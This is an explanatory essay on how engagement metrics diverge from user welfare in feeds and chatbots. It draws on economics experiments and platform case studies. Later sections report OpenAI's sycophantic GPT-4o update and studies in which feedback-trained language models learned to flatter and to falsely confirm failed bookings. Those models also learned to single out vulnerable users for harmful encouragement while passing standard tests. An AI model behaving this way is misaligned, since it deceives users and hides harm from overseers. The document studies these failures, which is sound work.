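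*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) provides some of the best evidence, from a large randomised experiment at an online retailer that Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more than those who saw a list of bestsellers. The paper also estimates consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what it costs. Someone who would pay up to $300 for a lamp and gets it for $200 gains $100. Personalisation raised consumer surplus substantially, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) reports that the gains were uneven.

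In another field experiment, Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, found that recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of the retailer's sales. The retailer kept two-thirds as extra revenue, and customers got the rest, about 1.3% of sales, by paying lower prices. Customers also searched less. Each recommended product page they viewed replaced 0.63 category page views and 0.14 search page views.

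Donnelly and colleagues estimate how much shoppers value products from what the shoppers choose. This assumes that choices reflect value, so the estimate cannot test whether they do. The assumption is fairly safe for furniture, because buyers spend their own money and have time to compare, but less safe for a feed, where the next video is free and may start by itself.

### Two selves and one screen

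Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may think the guest wants a refill, but the guest may hope someone takes the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", the item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

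While the reflective self is still interested, an item gives it an average value of v. After each item, there is a probability q that it wants another, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items bring it nothing and still cost W, but the session continues until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, so

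session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5, so each video the user wants brings a net gain of 0.5 and each unwanted one brings a net loss of 1.

| Feed | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer, p = 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish, p = 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
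| More moreish still, p = 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Two changes to the original feed each lengthen sessions from 10 videos to 14, but one raises the user's utility from 5 to 7 and the other lowers it to 1. A company that measures only session length cannot distinguish between them. If it keeps the feed with the longest sessions, the user watches 15 videos and is no better off than without the app.

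If p rises to 0.86, the user watches six unwanted videos, utility falls to −1, and the reflective self stops opening the app. The company would see sessions grow steadily until the user suddenly quit. The company in this model only wants to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats longer sessions as a sign that users are happier.

### When engagement and welfare agree

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the most engagement can be worse for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish (harder to stop consuming) than the best feed, or it may hold the user's interest longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. For example, a person who wants to fix a tap may watch all of a ten-part series when one short video would have been enough.

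If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the highest utility possible. Moreishness can even help users when it comes with more enjoyable content. Suppose raising p from 0 towards 1 in the original feed also raises v from 1.5 towards 2.5. The user's utility is highest, at 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last 12 videos. As p rises further, sessions get longer but utility falls, reaching zero at about 24 videos per session.

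Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, consider which item people choose rather than how long they stay. They separate an item's enrichment, the value the user gets from it, from its temptation, its pull at the moment of choice. The user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The options include whatever the user could do away from the platform. In this example, λ is 0.25, so temptation counts three times as much as enrichment.

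| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Online gambling (elsewhere) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying (elsewhere) | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because gambling has the higher score. Cat videos would give the user an enrichment of 2, and the science show would give 5. If the user would otherwise study, the science show does harm, because it replaces an activity with an enrichment of 9. A longer list can also do harm, because someone who sees both the science show and the cat videos will choose the cat videos.

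Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, a recommender that maximised clicks served people better than one that used their ratings, because it kept them from doing something worse. Clicks were a poor guide when the platform tempted people away from better things. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the results cannot show which situation is more common. The researchers think the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than social networks, where people have seen a post almost as soon as it appears.

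### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences among 806 US users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

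The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD). By convention, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and one of 0.5 SD is medium.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author seems angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Twitter's experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the service than a chronological timeline. Yet the users in this study liked the ranked tweets only slightly more, and they liked the ranked political tweets less. Those political tweets also made them feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD). But tweets in the ranked timeline made readers a little happier on average (0.12 SD) as well as angrier. The study is good evidence that ranking by engagement selects political posts badly, but only weakly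 supports that conclusion for posts in general.

Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The new timeline had less anger and more happiness than Twitter's ranked one. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. A feed that gives people what they say they want could therefore be more one-sided. The researchers could not test whether people would welcome more civil posts from the other side, because they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had been picked for engagement.

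### How much use comes from poor self-control

In the two-selves model, part of each session is time the reflective self did not want to spend. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated the size of that part in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for their apps. Participants could not easily override a limit, and they got no reward for setting one. Even so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Over 12 weeks, this group used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without the tool. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. They would have little reason to do this if they already spent their time as they wished.

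A second treatment tested whether use is a habit. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so using less now evidently leads people to use less later.

The researchers combined both results in a model to estimate the total effect of removing self-control problems. Use would fall directly by the 22 minutes, and weaker habits would increase the reduction over time to 48 minutes a day, or 31%. The model assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

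If 31% of use is unwanted, people would still choose more than two-thirds of their use on reflection. The 31% figure also doesn't measure how much the unwanted use reduces the benefit they get. In the example above, four of the 14 videos (29%) in the more moreish feed were unwanted, and they cut utility by 80%, from 5 to 1. If each wanted video had a value of 3 instead of 1.5, the same four would cut utility by only 20%, from 20 to 16.

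Participants in both treatment groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones. Those paid to cut back also found it easier to concentrate, but changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. Brookings (2026) reports that courts found Meta and Google liable for deliberately addictive design in March 2026.

### Platforms that users would pay to switch off

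People can also keep using something they wish did not exist, without any failure of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students' answers could determine real payments and deactivations, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

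The researchers asked each user to name three prices. The first was for giving up the account while everyone else kept theirs. The second was for giving it up when the other participants at the same university had also been asked to. The third was for deactivating all the participants' accounts, including the user's own.

| What the user would give up | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account only | $55 | $47 |
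| Own account, with others asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| All participants' accounts together | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that users would pay, on average, to have everyone's accounts switched off. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this. For TikTok, the average payment rises to $43 when students who do not use it are included, according to the researchers' summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

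These prices are consistent if being left out makes users worse off. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, having TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. If that user would still need $55 to leave alone, being without TikTok while others have it must be worth −$79. Students most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

A company would count these students as a success by almost any business metric, since they visit often and would turn down a fair sum of money to leave. Even retention, which in the two-selves model is a sign that the reflective self approves, would be misleading, because each student's decision to stay is reasonable given what the others do.

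The researchers asked the same questions about map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. Users valued map apps less when everyone would lose them, but still placed a large positive value on them. Participants put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would really happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely favored it even more, so doubts about the offer probably did not create the result.

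### Experiments that change the feed

Neither the addiction study nor the student study changed how a feed ranks posts. Several other experiments did, but most of them measured political attitudes rather than whether people were better off. They usually measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political party and its supporters. This dislike matters for society, but a person who dislikes opponents less may not enjoy the feed more.

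Early results were mostly null. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of experiments that researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. Polarisation did not change when feeds were chronological, left out reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X to either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement and political opinions as mixed, and polarisation did not change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that the change in engagement was mild and not statistically significant.

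The same paper simulates a chronological feed for everyone. In the simulation, users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts on average, but engagement rose in about a third of the months studied. The debate also became consistently less segregated. An experiment that changes feeds for only some users could miss a change like this, because segregation depends on how the whole network behaves.

Changing which posts people see has had more effect than changing only their order in time. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to show people on X more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. According to Stray and colleagues, people's feelings towards the other party changed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

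Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. It assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity higher, and one of them also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or would interest people in both parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

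| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Change |
|---|---|
| Gap in warmth towards own and other party | −1.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Reported experience of the platforms | Slightly worse |
| Well-being | No detectable effect |

The fall in polarisation is small, but it would offset roughly two and a half years of the rise in the United States, where polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Users reported slightly worse experiences, which is consistent with their spending less time on Facebook and Reddit but not with their spending more time on X, unless experiences differed between the platforms.

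The null result on well-being is informative because the experiment was large. With 3,739 responses to the final survey, even a simple comparison would detect a difference of about 0.1 SD most of the time. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, at least for people who also use the platforms' ordinary phone apps, which the extension could not change. However, none of the five alternatives was designed mainly to give users what they value, so a feed designed for that purpose might still affect well-being.

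### Can people's stated wishes be trusted?

People don't have to act on their survey answers, so they may describe the person they would like to be. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* first, and returned it four months later, unwatched. A recommender that relied only on such choices would fill the page with films nobody starts. But the researcher did want to see the film, and after choosing easier options for months, eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

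This objection is strongest against the study by Milli and colleagues, where participants only had to say whether they wanted similar tweets. It is weaker against the other two studies, where people gave up money or accepted limits they could not easily undo.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what users want on reflection should count over what they choose in the moment. But someone who planned to watch a documentary and chose a comedy after a hard day has not necessarily made a mistake, and no experiment can settle how much weight each wish deserves.

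The people who take part in these studies may also differ from other users. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. If the others were more attached to the apps, the true average would be less negative and might be positive, especially for Instagram, where it was only −$6. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey. Allcott and colleagues estimated a larger effect of self-control problems after adjusting their sample to resemble the US population, but the adjustment corrects only for known characteristics such as age, not for a special interest in using one's phone less.

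A more basic limitation is that most of the strong evidence concerns whole platforms rather than ranking alone. Students who would pay to switch off TikTok may object to its ranking, to social pressure or to the hours their friends spend on it. Non-users would still be left out if TikTok showed posts in chronological order. People may also open their phones too often because of messages and notifications, regardless of how posts are ranked. Studies that isolate the ranking have found smaller effects, such as the 0.18 SD fall in how much users wanted Twitter's political posts.

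A more direct test would give people feeds that rank for different goals, keep them on those feeds for several months, and then ask how much money they would accept to give up their feed. The test would have to include phones, where much of the habitual use takes place. It would also have to assign whole groups of friends to the same feed, because people who switch alone may want the old feed back only to keep up with their friends.

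## What happens when publishers, sellers and chatbots adapt to the metric?

In experiments that rerank a feed for some of its users, researchers treat the available posts as fixed. After a full launch, the people who make posts, videos and adverts can see what now gets shown and make more of it, so Goodhart's law applies to them as well as to the model.

Suppose a video site has 100 useful videos with a CTR of 6% and 100 poor ones with a CTR of 3%. Ranking by CTR puts all the useful videos first. The makers of the poor videos then switch to sensational thumbnails, which double their CTR. Both groups now have a CTR of 6%, so ranking by CTR no longer separates them, even though it did so perfectly on last year's data.

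An A/B test can't show in advance how publishers will adapt to a new ranker. If only 1% of users have the new ranker, publishers still reach 99% of their audience through the old one and have little reason to change what they post. A later holdback, which keeps some users on the old ranker after launch, can't measure the effect either, because both groups' posts come from the same changed supply.

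### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted views. YouTube (2012) explained in a September blog post why it had switched to watch time. The old system had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned, including some with revealing thumbnails. The new one favoured videos that added to the total time a viewer spent on the site, counting whatever the viewer watched next. YouTube changed its suggested videos first, in March, and later extended the change to search.

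Views fell sharply. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes the engineer Cristos Goodrow alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. By May, average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Some creators lost so many views and so much advertising income that they phoned to say the site must be broken.

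Other video makers had begun adapting to what they thought the new metric was. According to YouTube, some made shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and some made longer ones to collect more minutes. Suppose people watch 40% of a ten-minute video, or four minutes. If its maker cuts it to four minutes and people watch 90%, the share rises but watch time falls to 3.6 minutes. If the maker instead pads the original to 20 minutes without adding anything new and people watch 25%, watch time rises to five minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic was sure to work, since viewers may leave a video that drags on.

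The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, but it cited only viewing figures and no separate measure of satisfaction. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can also mean that people find it harder to stop.

### Facebook's turn to comments and reshares

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that News Feed would put interactions between friends and family first. He said research had found passive viewing worse for well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

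Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with a points system.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 300 likes and five significant comments scores 450. An article that starts an argument, with 50 likes and 40 significant comments, scores 1,250.

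The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best under the new ranking. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform."

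Political parties reported the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

None of this is experimental evidence. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had reason to dislike the change. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages, but it covers 15 months that began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the new ranking. The reports are credible because people in several countries described the same shift, and a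 system that awarded 30 points for a comment gave them an obvious reason to make it.

Facebook's data scientists looked for ways to fix the problems that MSI had helped to cause. One part of the system, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook reduced it for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote after a meeting with Zuckerberg that he was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

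In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is probably true, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the change altered what publishers and parties chose to post. Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, replied formally in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He accused the newspaper of cherry-picking from leaked material and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research, but he did not discuss the 2018 change itself.

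### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what creators would do if they responded perfectly to a ranking. Each creator chooses how much quality, q, to put into an item and how many tricks, g, such as sensational headlines. In the simplest version,

engagement = q + g

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of tricks, which is always lower than the cost of quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows its item. Users refuse any item that would leave them worse off, so the platform shows the most engaging item they would accept.

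Suppose there are two creators, t and α are both 1, and tricks cost nothing.

| Item | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Some quality, no tricks | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Some quality, more tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

Each creator adds free tricks until the user's benefit reaches zero. After that, the creator can raise engagement only by improving the item, which allows more tricks. Higher-quality items therefore also have more clickbait, such as sensational headlines.

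Suppose one creator is equally likely to choose any quality level from 0 to 1. If the other chooses level q, it spends q and wins with probability q, so it breaks even at every level and can do no better than choosing at random too. The better of the two choices then averages 2/3. If the platform ranked by quality instead, creators would choose quality in the same way but drop the tricks. If it chose items at random, they would put no effort into quality or tricks.

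| The platform chooses by | Average quality | Average tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement produces by far the most engagement, but Immorlica and colleagues prove that users would be better off with items chosen at random whenever all users are equally tolerant and an item made with no effort is worth something to them (α above zero). If such an item is worth nothing, users gain nothing under either system.

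When users differ in how many tricks they tolerate, ranking by engagement can benefit them more or less than a random draw. It can do better with two fairly similar groups, because an item with few enough tricks to keep the less tolerant users still gives the more tolerant ones some benefit. In the paper's examples, it again does worse than a random draw when the groups are far apart. With many distinct groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less total engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at one small audience and has little reason to invest in quality.

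Making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what equally tolerant users see, because creators who still need tricks to win have less effort left for quality. The researchers suggest that a platform could raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it. But in the example above, tricks already take no effort, and users still gain nothing.

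The model assumes that people can tell whether an item is worth their time before they open it. Clickbait often works because they can't, so some real users may end up worse off than if they had opened nothing. The paper's test on real data is also weak. It uses the survey of Twitter users by Milli and colleagues, and measures tricks by anger and quality by the number of favourites. Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites (a rank correlation of 0.13 in Twitter's ranked feed), but favourites are a form of engagement, so anger may simply attract them.

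### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Publishers have to notice what a ranking favours before they can respond, but a chatbot's developer can adapt the model in a single update by training it directly on users' reactions.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them to please them. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

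OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

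The weight given to user ratings can decide which answer scores higher overall. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.93 to 0.83. If they count equally, the flattering one does, by 1.5 to 1.3. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not report how much each change contributed.

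The model did well on offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add, in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that staff called this version HH. Four employees said its users were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong. One member told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss the problem.

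OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had only the unease of a few expert testers to weigh against good metrics. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

Complaints began at once. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the effect, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the restored version. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

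OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user rating a single reply may enjoy the praise and notice only after many conversations that the chatbot praises every idea. A short A/B test based on such ratings has the same weakness.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
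- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.

### Engagement after the withdrawal

OpenAI continued to track how often people came back. A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and that returning users showed ChatGPT was useful. That may be so for most people, but a month-long study of 981 users by OpenAI and MIT found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a rise in use could come partly from people who are doing badly.

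GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less flattering and better at recognising distress, and some users found it cold. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), a column whose author discloses that their partner works at Anthropic, reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

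Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, report that OpenAI had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion its leaders had wanted by the end of 2025. They say growth began to slow when GPT-5 was released. But users had complained about the model's abilities as well as its manner, and Google's Gemini was growing quickly, so we can't tell from the shortfall how much the loss of flattery slowed growth.

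Training chatbots for longer conversations might encourage them to express romantic interest or claim to be sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines users who had exchanged as many as tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as it did after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These messages may not cause the longer conversations, since people already attached to a chatbot may both send such messages and talk for longer. But a developer who trained a chatbot on conversation length would still be rewarding the replies associated with longer conversations.

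### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The researchers chose situations in which a harmful answer might please someone, and within a few rounds the model was giving harmful answers.

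For example, users gave bad ratings when the model admitted that a booking had failed. They could not see the booking system, so the model learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval.

In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. An A/B test that averages over all users would hardly reveal this. If the 2% went from approving of 40% of replies to approving of 90%, the overall approval rate would rise by one percentage point, a small gain with no visible harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

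Remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

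In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for customers, voters and readers. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. A language model playing 20 different people chose between them, and the researchers trained each model on the version that most of the 20 preferred. The table gives the results for a variant in which the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. The last two columns give the share of messages that another model judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

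| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and less deceptive. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Out of 1,024 messages in each test, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

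The paper's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The "sales" are also choices between two pitches, with no option to buy neither.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, training still increased win rates, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language. But election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

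In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated win rate. The gain in appeal was therefore real, at least for people reading two descriptions side by side. Most of the descriptions contained no false claims, so the result doesn't show that people liked the false claims.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. Their experiments show what a model will learn if such people exist, but they don't measure how many there are. OpenAI's experience is better evidence that real users reward flattery, although the company has not published the A/B test results.

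Real audiences can also punish deception in ways that a simulated choice leaves out. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product's listing. The simulated shoppers never received the case. A real shop would hear from buyers who did receive it. If the shop counted returns and complaints as well as sales, it would train its model on different feedback.

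## What can be measured besides engagement, and what does it cost?

Besides measuring engagement, a social platform can ask people whether a post was worth their time, record what they block, or pay people to rate posts for quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what companies have learned from doing so. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. It lists public evidence, much of it from leaked Facebook documents, separately from what participants said about their own companies.

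### Adding a term to the ranking score

Most feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as Instagram's Explore page does. A company can add another signal as one more term:

Score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(good survey answer) + …

Suppose a platform surveys users about whether a post was worth their time, and uses a model to predict how likely each user is to say yes. A post that starts an argument about parking competes in the ranking with a guide to repairing bicycles.

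| Prediction | Weight | Parking argument | Bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *Score from engagement alone* | | *0.70* | *0.45* |
| "Worth my time" | 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| *Score with the survey term* | | *1.60* | *1.65* |

The argument ranks above the guide on engagement alone, but the order reverses at any survey weight above 1.67. The choice of weight therefore matters as much as the choice of survey question.

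In practice, predictions of survey answers are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. If half of all answers are good, a well-calibrated model with that correlation would put the chance of a good answer between 40% and 60% in about two-thirds of its predictions. If these predictions have a small weight in the ranking score, they change the order only of posts whose scores are already close.

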